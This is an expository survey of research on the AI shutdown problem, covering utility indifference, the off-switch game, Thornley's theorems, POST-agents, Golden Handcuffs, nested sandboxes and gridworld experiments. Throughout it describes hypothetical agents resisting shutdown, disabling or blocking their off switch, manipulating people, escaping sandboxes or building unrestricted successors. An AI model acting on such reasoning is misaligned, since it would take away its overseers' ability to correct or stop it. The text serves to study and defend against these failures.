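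Suppose the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it just watches, it expects 5. It could instead build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then go unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the agent's average reward without a press would be 10. The compensation gives it 10 after a press too, so it builds the arm, even though the coin still lands tails half the time. By the same logic, an agent that expected people to shut it down after good news would have an incentive to change those people. The method therefore fails to remove the incentives to cause and prevent a press, even though the agent won't give up any reward merely to change how likely a press is.

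Attempts to repair Armstrong's proposal had similar problems. One idea was to fix the weights at, say, 75% for no press and 25% for a press, whatever the real probability. If an asteroid is almost certain to hit the Earth, such an agent can arrange to press the button only if it hits, which lowers the chance of a collision to 25% in the agent's calculation. Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor considered using the true probability of a press and looking for an action that is still best given the probability it leads to. In the asteroid case there may be no such action, because each choice changes the probability, which in turn changes the best choice. They also considered treating the press as an outside intervention unconnected to the asteroid, but an agent that reasons this way may assign almost no probability to the world it is in.

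*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that small gains or losses can also decide whether an indifferent agent accepts shutdown. In a simple version of indifference, an agent that reaches a point where people can stop it values shutdown as much as carrying on. It accepts shutdown if a detour around that point would leave it slightly worse off, but takes the detour if it would gain slightly, perhaps by using the button's parts for something else. Keeping the agent exactly indifferent at all times leaves its choice undefined. A person could break the ties, but then the agent would defer whenever its actions could affect the chance of a shutdown, and there would be little point in giving it autonomy.

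Goldstein (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, defends giving an agent the goal of being shut down rather than making it indifferent to shutdown. Such an agent will press its own off button if it has access to it, and if it finds a way to escape human control, it will shut down instead of harming anyone. Goldstein considers the danger that the agent will manipulate people into shutting it down less serious than Soares and colleagues did. But the reply that the agent will press the button itself doesn't help when the agent can't reach it, which is the case that worried Soares and colleagues.

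Even if the two goals were combined perfectly, designers would still have to write U_S, and a safe state can be hard to define. An agent halfway through constructing a building might have to stay on for days to take everything apart. A rule that the agent must preserve its switch above all else would be no better, because it might spend enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. Soares and colleagues concluded that no known solution met all five requirements.

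### A robot that is unsure what people want

One commenter objected that Armstrong's approach treats a symptom. People usually accept correction because they realise they may be wrong, and an indifferent agent has no such doubt. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) bases its design on this kind of doubt. The robot's only goal is to do what is best for a particular person, but it isn't certain what that is.

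The game has one round, and the robot moves first. It can act at once, bypassing the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it proceed or switches it off. The person knows how much the action is worth to her but can't simply write this down for the robot.

Suppose the robot believes that the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and that the person never makes a mistake.

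| Robot's move | If the action is good (0.6) | If the action is bad (0.4) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Propose the action and wait | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Waiting is best because the person will block the action exactly when it is bad. The robot keeps the switch working because the person's decision contains information it lacks, so it doesn't need to value obedience for its own sake.

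The person's choice has to depend on what the action is worth. If she pressed the button at random half the time, waiting would be worth 1, which is less than the 2 from acting at once. A random press is like a lightning strike, and the robot would have reason to protect itself from it. In general, the advantage of waiting is

Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max(E[U], 0)

where U is the unknown value of the action and π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action of that value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ is never negative if the person is perfectly rational. It is positive if the robot also thinks that the action could turn out to be either good or bad.

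### How reliable the person has to be

People make mistakes, however. If the person decides wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e. With an error rate of 10%, waiting is worth 5. At 40%, it is worth 2, the same as acting at once. At error rates above 40%, the robot does better by disabling the switch.

The threshold is 40% because the robot would also be wrong 40% of the time if it acted on its own judgement. If it believes the action is good with probability p, where p is at least one half, and the person's error rate is e, waiting is better than acting by 10(1 − p − e). The robot therefore defers only to someone who makes fewer mistakes than it expects to make itself. If it is 95% confident, the person's error rate has to be below 5%. If it is certain, it gains nothing by waiting even for someone who never makes mistakes, and any chance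 of a mistake gives it a reason to bypass the person.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find a similar balance with more realistic assumptions. The robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and the person makes more mistakes when less is at stake. The advantage of waiting is then

Δ = σ² · E[π′] − |μ| · Pr(C)

where π′ is how quickly the probability of approval rises with the value of the action, and Pr(C) is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows as the robot becomes less certain, and depends on how well the person can tell good actions from bad ones. The second is what the robot would lose if the person overruled it at random.

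Sometimes a robot is right not to defer to a person who tries to switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where a big red off switch within the child's reach would be irresponsible. A robot that is more uncertain about its goal than the evidence warrants is easy to correct, but it chooses badly and achieves less for the person it serves. In their simulations, this loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from.

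Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, removed the assumptions about normal distributions and particular patterns of error and showed that the robot's choice depends on only five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value when good and when bad, and how often the person decides correctly in each case.

A careless supervisor who approves everything is right about every good action and wrong about every bad one. In the example, waiting for her decision is then worth 6 − 4 = 2, the same as acting at once. The robot therefore has no reason to keep its off switch, and if waiting takes any time, it has a reason to remove the switch.

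Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, object that it is unrealistic for Wängberg and colleagues to represent a mistaken person as someone trying to minimise her own utility. With only two options, though, this is equivalent to saying that she sometimes picks the wrong one, and the value of waiting is the same. Their more important objection is that the robot's beliefs are given in the earlier models, whereas a real system would have to learn them from people's choices.

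The robot therefore learns from the person's stated preferences before it acts. A perfectly rational person always keeps control, but someone whose reasoning is limited keeps it only if the robot models its own uncertainty about her preferences. A system that produces a single best estimate, as standard neural networks do, doesn't meet this condition. Even a robot that meets it will bypass someone who makes too many mistakes. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) presents the same result and adds that the proof assumes both sides know the robot's initial beliefs, which is unlikely in practice.

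Benavoli and colleagues also see a problem in how developers train language models on human preferences. Annotators usually have to pick the better of two answers, even when they can't compare the two. They may choose differently on another day, which makes them look less rational to the system than they are. In the off-switch game, a robot has less reason to defer to a person who looks irrational. Benavoli and colleagues propose letting annotators say that two answers are incomparable.

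### When the robot's model is wrong

In their 2015 paper, Soares and colleagues had already questioned uncertainty as a remedy. They describe an agent whose goal is to maximise people's internal satisfaction, and which is uncertain how to do this. Its programmers assume that they can correct it by expressing their dissatisfaction. The agent would try to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would resist being turned off to stop it from drugging them. The programmers' mistake lies in the goal itself, and the agent is uncertain only about how to achieve that goal.

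Carey (2017) gives a numerical example of this kind of mistake. A robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action that is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. Only the person knows which, and the robot has to learn it from her orders. One robot in ten has a sign error in its reward function, so it counts the −50 as +54. The faulty robot takes the risky action in either case and ignores an order to shut down, because nothing it could learn from the order would make the risky action look worse than the safe one. The fault and the bad outcome coincide in 5% of cases, which gives the person an average loss of 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the other cases can't make up for this loss, whatever orders she gives.

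A hard-coded override fixes this. If the robot has to obey a shutdown order, the person can tell it to take the safe action and shut it down if it doesn't. This is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 on average. But if the faulty robot can reach the risky outcome without passing the point where people can stop it, it will do so, and the average result is again a loss of 2.5.

Smitha Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had argued that some disobedience is desirable. They proved that a robot with correct beliefs about the person does at least as well, on average, when it departs from her orders as when it follows them. To guard against a wrong model, they suggested that the robot obey at first and check whether its model predicts the orders it receives. If the predictions are poor, it should keep obeying. Carey replied that a robot can pass this check and still be faulty. For example, it might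 treat two actions as one and always perform the worse of them. It would predict every order correctly, but if the better action were shutting down, it would never shut down.

The disagreement is about what the switch is for. Letting a robot overrule a confused person makes sense if designers can get the robot's model right. But people want a kill switch for cases where the designers got something wrong, and then the robot's confidence is part of the error. Carey therefore asked for a small shutdown module that developers can verify separately and that works even if the rest of the system contains serious errors. The system should also have no incentive to remove the module and a slight incentive to keep it. He thought such a system was feasible within the same framework but didn't build one.

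Hadfield-Menell and colleagues named another limitation of their game, which is that the robot can learn what the person wants only from her decision about the switch. A robot with another source of information may disable the switch, learn from that source, and then decide. In the example with 0.6 and 0.4, doing this is worth 6 if the source is always right, while waiting for a person who is wrong 10% of the time is worth 5. *The Veto Variable* (2026) therefore makes deference depend on the information available to the agent, as well as on how well its uncertainty matches the facts. This is a serious restriction for any system that can search a person's messages or run its own experiments.

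### Putting obedience above the task

If an agent decides whether to obey by comparing expected values, a big enough reward or a bad enough error can lead it to disobey. Benavoli and colleagues propose giving the shutdown instruction lexical priority, which works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only when the first letters match. The agent would first compare options by whether they obey the instruction, and consider the task only among those that do. No amount of success at the task could make up for evading a shutdown. The priority has to depend on what the person has said, so that the agent stays on when nobody has told it to stop.

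Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives an agent five separate scores with large but finite weights. In order of importance, they are for deferring to the person, keeping the switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. He first proves that no single reward can meet all five of the 2015 requirements across a class of environments. These environments include one action that shuts the agent down for a reward of 0 and another that permanently replaces its reward with a constant more than twice the normal maximum. An agent that maximises one sum of rewards has a reason to choose the second action.

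In the one-round version of Nayebi's design, the agent scores +1 for proposing an action and waiting, and −1 for acting at once or switching itself off. The weights are set so that no gain on the lower-ranked scores can outweigh this difference, so the agent waits no matter how unreliable the person is. The design also avoids an odd effect found by Garber and colleagues, in which giving the person more information can weaken an ordinary agent's incentive to wait. If the system learns the five scores imperfectly, the probability of a violation stays within a limit proportional to the errors.

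The guarantee is strong largely because the score for waiting already contains the behaviour to be proved. But Nayebi also proves that an agent can obey perfectly and still do harm on average. He can rule this out only by assuming a vigilant person who stops the agent whenever stopping is better than continuing. An agent that waits for approval of every action also gets less done. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that technical solutions impose a high "safety tax" on performance, and that developers need better evidence of how likely agents are to resist shutdown before they can judge whether the loss in performance is justified.

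### Golden Handcuffs

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent that hands over control when it is unsure what will happen next. The agent is a version of the idealised planner AIXI. Its real rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but it initially believes a reward could be as low as −L, where L is a large number. Long experience makes it confident that familiar situations won't lead to −L, but it is less confident about new ones, where it has little to gain and a great deal to lose.

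At each step, the agent estimates the discounted average reward of its best plan. If the estimate is −1 or lower, a mentor, who can be a human operator or a program that people trust, chooses the next action instead. If L is 1,000, a 0.2% chance of receiving −L forever is enough to trigger the handover, because the average would be just below −1 even if every other outcome brought the maximum reward of 1.

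The agent also hands over control at random so that it can learn from its mentors. At step t, it does this with probability t^(−1/3), which is one in ten at step 1,000 and one in a hundred at step 1,000,000. The mentor then stays in control for a number of steps that slowly increases over time.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove two guarantees for an agent whose initial beliefs give some probability to the true environment. The first is that the agent eventually does at least about as well as its best mentor on all but a vanishing share of steps, even though mentors are in control less and less often. The second, on safety, covers any event that a computer program can recognise from the agent's history. If the shortest such program is K bits long, and L is at least 2^(K+C) for a certain constant C, the agent's own planning will never cause the event before a mentor has caused it.

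L has to double for every extra bit in an event's description, so the guarantee works best for events that are simple to describe. Ignoring the constant, an event that takes 100 bits to describe would need an L of about 10³⁰. A larger L also makes the agent hand over control more readily. The protection also depends on what the mentors do, because each time they cause an event it becomes less new, and after enough repetitions the agent may cause it on its own.

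Unlike an ordinary kill switch, this doesn't require anyone to notice a problem and press a button. The agent's own estimate triggers the handover, and the mentor can then shut it down. Ebtekar and Cohen compare this design with an agent that plans as if a shutdown signal will never come. Such an agent might learn that its operators expect the button to work and would scrap a machine that ignored it. It could then conclude that it would have to act as if shut down after a press, and try to avoid this loss of reward by persuading people or gaining power over them. The Golden Handcuffs agent also plans as if it will never hand over control. Ebtekar and Cohen expect it to be more robust because the trigger is internal, but they don't prove this.

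No one has yet developed a computable version of the agent, though Ebtekar and Cohen suggest that existing machine-learning methods might approximate it. Even the ideal version can't tell a harmful novelty from a useful one, so it may be unable to achieve results that its mentors can't. It could also build a successor without the handcuffs, and a mentor who took control of the original might be unable to stop the successor.

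## Theorems on why agents interfere, and preferences designed to prevent it

Most designs so far leave some situation in which the agent gains by interfering with its switch. In *The shutdown problem*, the Oxford philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024) proves three theorems that help explain why. They show that agents that meet a few modest-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of their shutdown button, even when this sets back their goals. Designers can therefore be sure that an agent will leave the button alone only if they are sure it breaks at least one of the conditions.

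### From a preference to interference

The theorems describe an agent that has finished training. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, roughly one possible life of the agent. A lottery is a set of trajectories, each with the probability the agent assigns to it.

Suppose the agent believes that the chance of a button press is 50% if it leaves the button alone, 10% if it tries to prevent a press and 90% if it tries to cause one. A press shuts it down at once, and its choice affects nothing except these chances. If it prefers carrying on to shutting down, it tries to prevent a press, because that gives it a 90% chance of carrying on, compared with 50% if it leaves the button alone. If it prefers shutting down, it tries to cause a press. Even a very weak preference is enough, because interfering has no downside here.

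Thornley's First Theorem assumes that the agent looks at least one step ahead and wants a higher chance of getting what it prefers. It also assumes that the agent's preferences don't form cycles or depend on which other options are available, that the agent doesn't care how probability is divided between equally good outcomes, and that it has no objection to manipulating the button as such. Soares and colleagues had proved similar results for agents that maximise expected utility, but Thornley's theorem covers a wider class of agents.

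### Why the agent will usually have a preference

The First Theorem does not apply to an agent with no preference between shutting down and carrying on. The Second Theorem shows that agents will rarely lack such a preference if their preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options they prefer one or are exactly indifferent. Even the smallest improvement to one of two options turns exact indifference into a preference for the improved option.

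Thornley's example is an agent that discovers facts. Its trajectory may be short or long, and in each case it may find from 0 to 5 facts, which makes 36 pairs of one short and one long trajectory. If the agent is indifferent between finding 3 facts in a short trajectory and 3 in a long one, it must prefer 4 in a long one to 3 in a short one, because it prefers 4 facts to 3 when both trajectories are long. Each short trajectory can therefore be exactly as good as at most one long trajectory. This means the agent can be indifferent about at most 6 of the 36 pairs, and it has a reason to influence the button in the other 30 or more. An agent that cared less about the number of facts would have fewer such preferences, but it would be less useful.

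The Second Theorem doesn't settle whether the agent will prefer or oppose shutdown. In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár described conditions under which it would probably oppose shutdown. As Thorstad explains their argument, they start with a reward function that makes shutdown the best choice in an unfamiliar situation. They then swap the reward for being off with the reward for a state to which the agent can keep returning. If the agent discounts the future little enough, shutdown is no longer the best choice. Each such state yields another reward function under which shutdown isn't the best choice, so if training makes all of these functions equally likely, few agents will favour shutdown. Thorstad rejects the assumption that they are equally likely, because trained systems apply what they have learned to new cases. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely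 to steal an albino snake just because it never encountered one in training.

### What a patient agent will pay

In practice, an agent loses something by interfering, such as the minute of work it misses while disabling a button. The Third Theorem shows that this loss often won't deter an agent that plans for the future.

Suppose the fact-finding agent can discover 50 facts in step 1, after which someone presses the button. It could instead spend step 1 preventing the press, discover nothing, and then discover 101 facts in step 2. Thornley argues that a reasonably useful agent should prefer 101 facts in step 2 to 50 in step 1 when it is running in both steps. He also supposes that the agent doesn't mind whether it shuts down after step 1 or runs through step 2 without finding anything. It follows that the agent would give up the 50 facts in step 1 to prevent the press and find 101 in step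 2.

A more patient agent will sacrifice more facts to prevent the press. With a discount factor of γ, 101 facts found one step later are worth 101γ facts now, so the agent will sacrifice up to 10 facts when γ is 0.1, up to 50 when it is 0.5, and up to 90 when it is 0.9. Designers could make the agent less patient, but it would then neglect work that takes time to produce results.

The general proof also covers agents that would rather shut down. An agent with complete preferences prefers the longer trajectory, prefers the shorter one, or is indifferent between them. If it prefers the longer one, in some cases it accepts an early loss to keep running, and if it prefers the shorter one, in some cases it accepts an early loss to make the shutdown happen. An indifferent agent does the first in some cases and the second in others.

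The table gives the exact conditions. X, Y and Z are lotteries, and an agent weakly prefers X to Y if it likes X at least as much as Y. In the row for Patience, a trajectory is a list of utilities, which measure how far the agent achieves its goal at each step. The agent gets utility i at an earlier step and j at a later one, and a, b and c are the parts of the list that stay the same.

| Condition | Exact statement | Theorems |
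|---|---|---|
| Option Set Independence | If the agent weakly prefers X to Y given one set of options, it does so given every set | First, Second, Third |
| Transitivity | If it weakly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it weakly prefers X to Z | First, Second, Third |
| Backward Induction | It predicts which lottery it would choose or get at the next step, for each action now and each possible next state, and values its actions accordingly | First |
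| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | It is indifferent between trajectories that differ only in its actions in states where it could influence the button | First |
| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | It is indifferent between lotteries that differ only in how they divide probability between parts to which it is indifferent | First |
| Better Chances | For any p > q, it prefers X to Y if and only if it prefers pX + (1 − p)Y to qX + (1 − q)Y | First |
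| Completeness | For all X and Y, it weakly prefers X to Y, or Y to X, or both | Second, Third |
| Pareto Indifference | It is indifferent between trajectories with the same utility at every step and the same time of shutdown | Third |
| Patience | Starting from ⟨a, i, b, j, c⟩, it would give up e at the earlier step to gain ke at the later one, but would refuse to gain e at the earlier step if this cost it le at the later one | Third |

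Here e is what the agent loses or gains early, and k and l are smaller for more patient agents. Whenever Patience holds for some set of values, the Third Theorem implies that the agent likes ⟨a, i, b, shutdown⟩, the trajectory that ends just before the later step, either less than ⟨a, i − e, b, j + ke, c⟩ or more than ⟨a, i + e, b, j − le, c⟩. The theorem is about the agent's preferences and doesn't show how often the agent will get a chance to interfere on terms it would accept.

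### Looking for a condition to break

Some of the conditions are hard to give up, because an agent that violated Backward Induction couldn't think even one step ahead, and one that violated Better Chances wouldn't act sensibly under uncertainty. Armstrong's indifference method violates Option Set Independence, but it has the flaws that Soares and colleagues found.

The obvious thing to change is the agent's indifference to manipulating the button. Designers could penalise the agent in training whenever it blocks someone's access. Thornley doubts this would be reliable, because the agent might learn to avoid only the penalised methods. It could still build a decoy button, talk people out of pressing the real one, or get another agent to block it. The aversion might also be too weak, lasting throughout training but giving way when the agent finds an unusually good opportunity to achieve its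 goal.

Thorstad objects that in the First Theorem, nobody has asked the agent to stop. His dog would rather eat the disgusting things it finds on walks, but it drops them when told to. A request may change an agent's preference in the same way. It is evidence that carrying on could do harm, as in the Off-Switch Game, and an agent that cares about people's wishes will not be indifferent between obeying a request and evading it. Both points assume that the agent gives some weight to people's wishes, whereas Thornley wants a safeguard in case training fails to make it do so. An agent could also interfere before anyone makes the request. But Thorstad is right that we can't infer from the theorems how likely a real system is to refuse a clear order.

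### Preferences only between trajectories of the same length

Thornley's own solution is to give up Completeness. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). A POST-agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories that end at the same time, but none between trajectories that end at different times.

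Here, an agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X when offered the two, and lacks a preference if it chooses at random. Thornley illustrates incomplete preferences with ice cream. Someone might choose at random between pistachio and mint, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet always choose mint with chips over plain mint. No scoring system can represent these preferences, because pistachio would need the same score as two flavours that score differently. This person has a preferential gap between pistachio and mint, meaning that a small improvement to one doesn't create a preference between them. A large enough change would create one. If the mint had raisins in it, for example, the person would choose pistachio. For a POST-agent, no improvement, however large, creates a preference between a longer trajectory and a shorter one.

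Thornley argues that a POST-agent faced with a shutdown would not choose at random and resist half the time, because a competent agent never chooses between fixed lengths. Whatever it does, it assigns some probability to stopping now and some to stopping later, and its actions only shift these probabilities. An agent that assigned zero probability to a length could never learn from later evidence that it had been wrong.

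Thornley then assumes that an agent with no preference between outcomes won't give anything up to shift probability between them. For example, someone who likes every flavour on a prize wheel equally won't bribe the ice-cream seller to bias the spin. Applied to trajectories, this assumption gives a property he calls Neutrality. Suppose two options allow the same trajectory lengths. If one option is at least as good as the other for every length, and better for some length, the agent always chooses it, whatever probabilities the two options give to each length.

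A numerical example shows why a neutral agent doesn't resist shutdown. The agent cares only about making paperclips, a goal nobody intended. If it allows the shutdown, it makes 1 paperclip in the first step and has a 10% chance of running for a second step, in which it would make 2 more. If it resists, it doesn't make the first paperclip, but its chance of running for a second step rises to 90%.

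| | Paperclips if it runs for one step | Paperclips if it runs for two steps | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 (probability 0.9) | 3 (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 (probability 0.1) | 2 (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises the average number of paperclips resists shutdown. A neutral agent compares the options separately for each of the two possible running times, finds that allowing shutdown gives one more paperclip in both cases, and allows it. Thornley expects the same reasoning to apply in almost every situation, because resisting nearly always uses time, energy or computing power that the agent could have spent on its goal. For the same reason, the agent won't use resources to bring about an earlier shutdown. The result holds even if the agent's goal is badly wrong, as it is here.

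A lot depends on the assumption that the agent won't give something up to make some lengths more likely than others. Every option in real use leaves all the lengths possible, so the agent never directly makes the random choices it learned in training. Thornley argues that ordinary training will also teach it not to make such sacrifices. A coffee-fetching agent that bribes the barista to hand over one of two identical cups is wasting its user's money, so training would discourage the bribe. It is less clear that the agent would apply this lesson to its own shutdown.

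### Can an agent keep such preferences?

An agent with incomplete preferences may be exploitable. Suppose it has mint ice cream with chocolate chips and someone offers pistachio in exchange. It has no preference between the two, so it may accept. If it is then offered plain mint for the pistachio, it may accept again, and it ends up with something it likes less than what it started with. Philosophers call a sequence of trades like this a money pump. An agent that foresaw such trades might complete its preferences to protect itself, and the Second Theorem would then apply to it.

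Thornley replies that the agent can avoid the loss by making a plan and sticking to it. It would refuse plain mint because it remembers giving up something better. Some philosophers consider this irrational, since the agent's current choice depends on its past trades. Thornley answers that designers only need agents to be able to behave this way. However, training would then have to produce this habit too.

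A commenter on *The shutdown problem: incomplete preferences as a solution*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, doubted that developers could instil a condition similar to Neutrality so firmly that it would hold in new situations. If they could, the commenter argued, they might as well use the same method to instil honesty. Thornley replied that simple conditions are easier to teach. Whether two trajectories have the same length is a simpler question than whether an action manipulates someone, which depends on complicated facts about what people want.

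### Does the agent stay useful?

Neutrality alone often doesn't determine what an agent chooses. Suppose an agent that manages a bank account can earn its user $1 now, or earn nothing now and $3 in a second step. Taking the dollar is better if the agent stops after one step, and waiting is better if it runs for two. Thornley therefore derives a stronger property, Neutrality+. The agent adds up the utility it expects for each possible run length, ignoring how likely each length is. If a dollar counts the same for every length, taking the money now scores 1 + 1 = 2 and waiting scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent waits.

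Ignoring the probabilities can also lead to bad decisions. If waiting earned only $1.50, it would score 1.5 and taking the dollar now would score 2, so the agent would take the dollar. Yet if the agent were 99% certain to run for two steps, waiting would earn the user about $1.49 on average. Designers can reduce this loss by training the agent to give more weight to the run lengths they expect, but the agent won't adjust these weights when the real chances change.

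Thorstad compares the POST-agent to someone who argues that paying tax is pointless because, whether or not he goes to jail, he would rather have kept the money. The argument ignores that paying makes jail less likely. In Thorstad's example, a game lasts two steps, but pressing a button extends it by three, which leaves time to collect a second coin. An ordinary learner presses the button. An agent trained to be neutral chooses at random between the short game and the long one, however many coins the long one offers.

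Thornley anticipated the comparison. The taxpayer makes a mistake because he would rather pay and stay free than keep his money and go to jail, whereas a POST-agent has no such preference between a long trajectory and a short one. The agent is therefore not inconsistent, but its user may well want the longer trajectory. For example, if a flat battery counts as a shutdown, a neutral robot has no reason to return to its charger just to keep running.

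### Interference that costs nothing

The proof doesn't cover cases where the agent gives up nothing by resisting. Thornley imagines an agent that builds a paperclip factory on top of its only shutdown button because that is the most convenient place. The agent blocks the button without trying to. He recommends having several ways to shut the agent down, so that it is very unlikely to block them all by accident. The operator would have to keep them in working order, since a neutral agent won't give up anything to repair a switch just to make a shutdown more likely.

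An agent could also build other agents that resist shutdown on its behalf. Thornley thinks this is unlikely to be a serious problem, because the easiest way for an agent to make another is to copy itself, and the copies would be neutral too. Making a capable agent that isn't neutral would probably require a new training process, which people could watch for.

In another exception, the agent learns something about itself from surviving. Suppose it believes that surviving after resisting would mean it is powerful enough to make 10 paperclips in the second step. Resisting is now better for the two-step trajectory and worse for the one-step trajectory, and Neutrality doesn't rule it out. Thornley replies that surviving after a feeble attempt would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would make only a feeble attempt. In his example, this raises its chance of a second step from 10%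 to 10.01%. That is reassuring if agents reason this way, but the reply depends on a guess about their beliefs that the theorem doesn't establish.

### Putting the order first

Benavoli and colleagues also use incomplete preferences, but their robot obeys because the shutdown instruction takes priority. They write each option as a pair [a, x], where x is an ordinary act and a is 1 if the robot shuts down and 0 if it stays on. The person's message contains an instruction a* and a record of her choices from various sets of options. The robot can block a shutdown by setting a to 0 or cause one by setting it to 1. Because the priority is lexical, once a* is 1 the robot prefers every option with a at 1 to every option with a at 0.

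This design gives up Completeness, since the robot need not rank acts that the person can't compare. Unlike Thornley's, it doesn't depend on gaps between stopping times. It also gives up Pareto Indifference, because two trajectories with the same utilities and the same shutdown time can differ in whether the person asked for it.

Absolute priority addresses Thornley's worry that an aversion to manipulating the button might be too weak, but the aversion could still be too narrow, because the robot has to recognise every way of blocking a shutdown, including ones nobody thought to tell it about. Another limitation is that the ranking applies to an instruction the person has already given, so by itself it doesn't stop the robot from influencing what she will say.

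### Shutdown as the primary goal

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) explores giving an AI the primary goal of being shut down and the secondary goal of doing its work. In the version Goldstein defends, shutdown is the only goal, and people remove barriers to it once the AI has completed its tasks.

Conitzer places the AI inside two nested sandboxes. The inner one is deliberately weak, the outer one is as strong as possible, and between them is a simple, fast shutdown button. An AI that can't get out of the inner sandbox can't reach the button, so it continues its work. Any dangerous ability should provide an easy way out of the inner sandbox. For example, a single visit to a certain public website could open it, so an AI that gained unrestricted access to the web would use that access to shut itself down. Puzzles about what other people are thinking could provide a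 way out for an AI that was becoming good at manipulation, provided they were easier than manipulating its users. The shutdown doesn't depend on anyone noticing the danger or being willing to give up a profitable system.

Such an agent can meet all the conditions of the First Theorem. Conitzer's design accepts that the agent will try to cause its own shutdown and uses this as the safeguard, so it gives up Thornley's requirement that an agent try neither to cause nor to prevent its shutdown. The Third Theorem points to the main risk, which is that a patient agent may sacrifice a great deal, or make others do so, to get to a button that is hard to reach. Conitzer mentions an AI that makes major changes to the world so that its shutdown can't fail, or creates other AIs to keep it off.

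The inner sandbox also has to be weak enough that the AI can escape it before it can manipulate people through its text channel. Otherwise, it may use them to reach its goal. Operators may be tempted to strengthen the inner sandbox each time the AI shuts itself down, until the safeguard no longer works. A sandbox that holds for years is also dangerous, because people could come to depend on the AI before it reaches the button.

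## Experiments on small learning agents

Many of these proposals are hard to build with current machine learning, and researchers have tried only a few on agents that learn. Most of the tests used gridworlds, small boards on which an agent moves one square at a time.

### The off-switch gridworld

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of such boards as safety tests. One, the off-switch environment, represents a warehouse where a robot has to walk through a narrow corridor to a goal. People work nearby, so the robot often has to stop to avoid running into them. One square in the corridor has a 50% chance of stopping the robot, which then stays there until the episode ends. A button elsewhere on the board disables this mechanism, but the robot has to make a detour to reach it.

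Each step loses the robot 1 point, reaching the goal earns 50, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses the board, gives the direct route as 8 steps long and the detour as 12. The direct route therefore earns 42 points if the robot isn't interrupted and −100 if it is, for an average of −29. The detour always earns 38, so an agent that maximises its reward should take it and press the button. Leike and colleagues wanted an agent that ignores the button, so they scored performance only on episodes without an interruption, where the direct route is better by 4 points.

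"AI Safety Gridworlds" tested two algorithms on the board. A2C is an on-policy method that adjusts the policy directly, and Rainbow is an off-policy method based on Q-learning that uses a neural network instead of a table. A2C learned to press the button, while Rainbow went straight to the goal. This matches Orseau and Armstrong's theoretical predictions for on-policy and off-policy learners.

Rainbow's success depended on two programming choices. The environment stops the robot by replacing its move to the left with a move up, which leaves it where it is. Leike and colleagues had to change Rainbow's code so that it learned from the upward move. Otherwise Rainbow would have recorded that moving left sometimes gets the robot stuck, and the stop would have counted against the direct route. They also left out n-step returns, a standard part of Rainbow that adds up the rewards from several recorded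 steps and makes the learner partly on-policy. A developer who used the standard version might get a different result.

A2C and Rainbow also differ in many ways besides being on-policy or off-policy. Leike and colleagues made a cleaner comparison on another board in the set by running Rainbow twice, once with its usual off-policy update and once with Sarsa's on-policy update. On this board, whisky lies on the direct path to the goal, and drinking it makes most of the robot's later moves random. The Sarsa version learned to avoid the whisky, but the off-policy version drank it because it estimated the value of each move as if it would always make the best move afterwards.

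Langlois and Everitt later repeated the off-switch test with several algorithms. Each algorithm went either towards the button in all ten of its training runs or away from it in all ten, which suggests that the choice depends on the learning rule rather than on luck in training.

Researchers still use the board, now to test language models. Both *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) and *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications* include it among their tests. The latter describes the layout and the possible moves to the agent in writing, without mentioning safety, and also places the same problems in office tasks such as moving a database. A model that reads such a description may work out what the button is for before it has been interrupted. The test then measures planning as well as the bias that an agent learns from being interrupted.

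### Moving the robot into a simulation

*Enter the Matrix* (Riedl and Harrison, 2017) proposed hiding the interruption from the learner. When someone presses the button, software disconnects the robot's program from its sensors and motors and connects it to a simulation of the same place and task. A person can then steer the real robot to safety while the program keeps earning reward in the simulation. If the program can't tell the simulation from reality, it never experiences a loss that it could avoid by disabling the button.

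Riedl and Harrison considered simpler remedies insufficient. Hiding the button doesn't work in general, because a robot can learn that it gets more reward after locking a certain door, even if it doesn't know that the door leads to the button. Giving the robot extra reward during a stop requires choosing the right amount and crediting it to the right states.

Returning the program to the robot is harder than moving it into the simulation. If the software reconnected the program directly, the program would suddenly be away from its work and would lose reward on the way back. The software therefore has a copy of the program, with learning switched off, drive the real robot while the original keeps learning in the simulation. Once the robot reaches a state that gives the highest reward the program has ever received, the software deletes the copy and reconnects the original.

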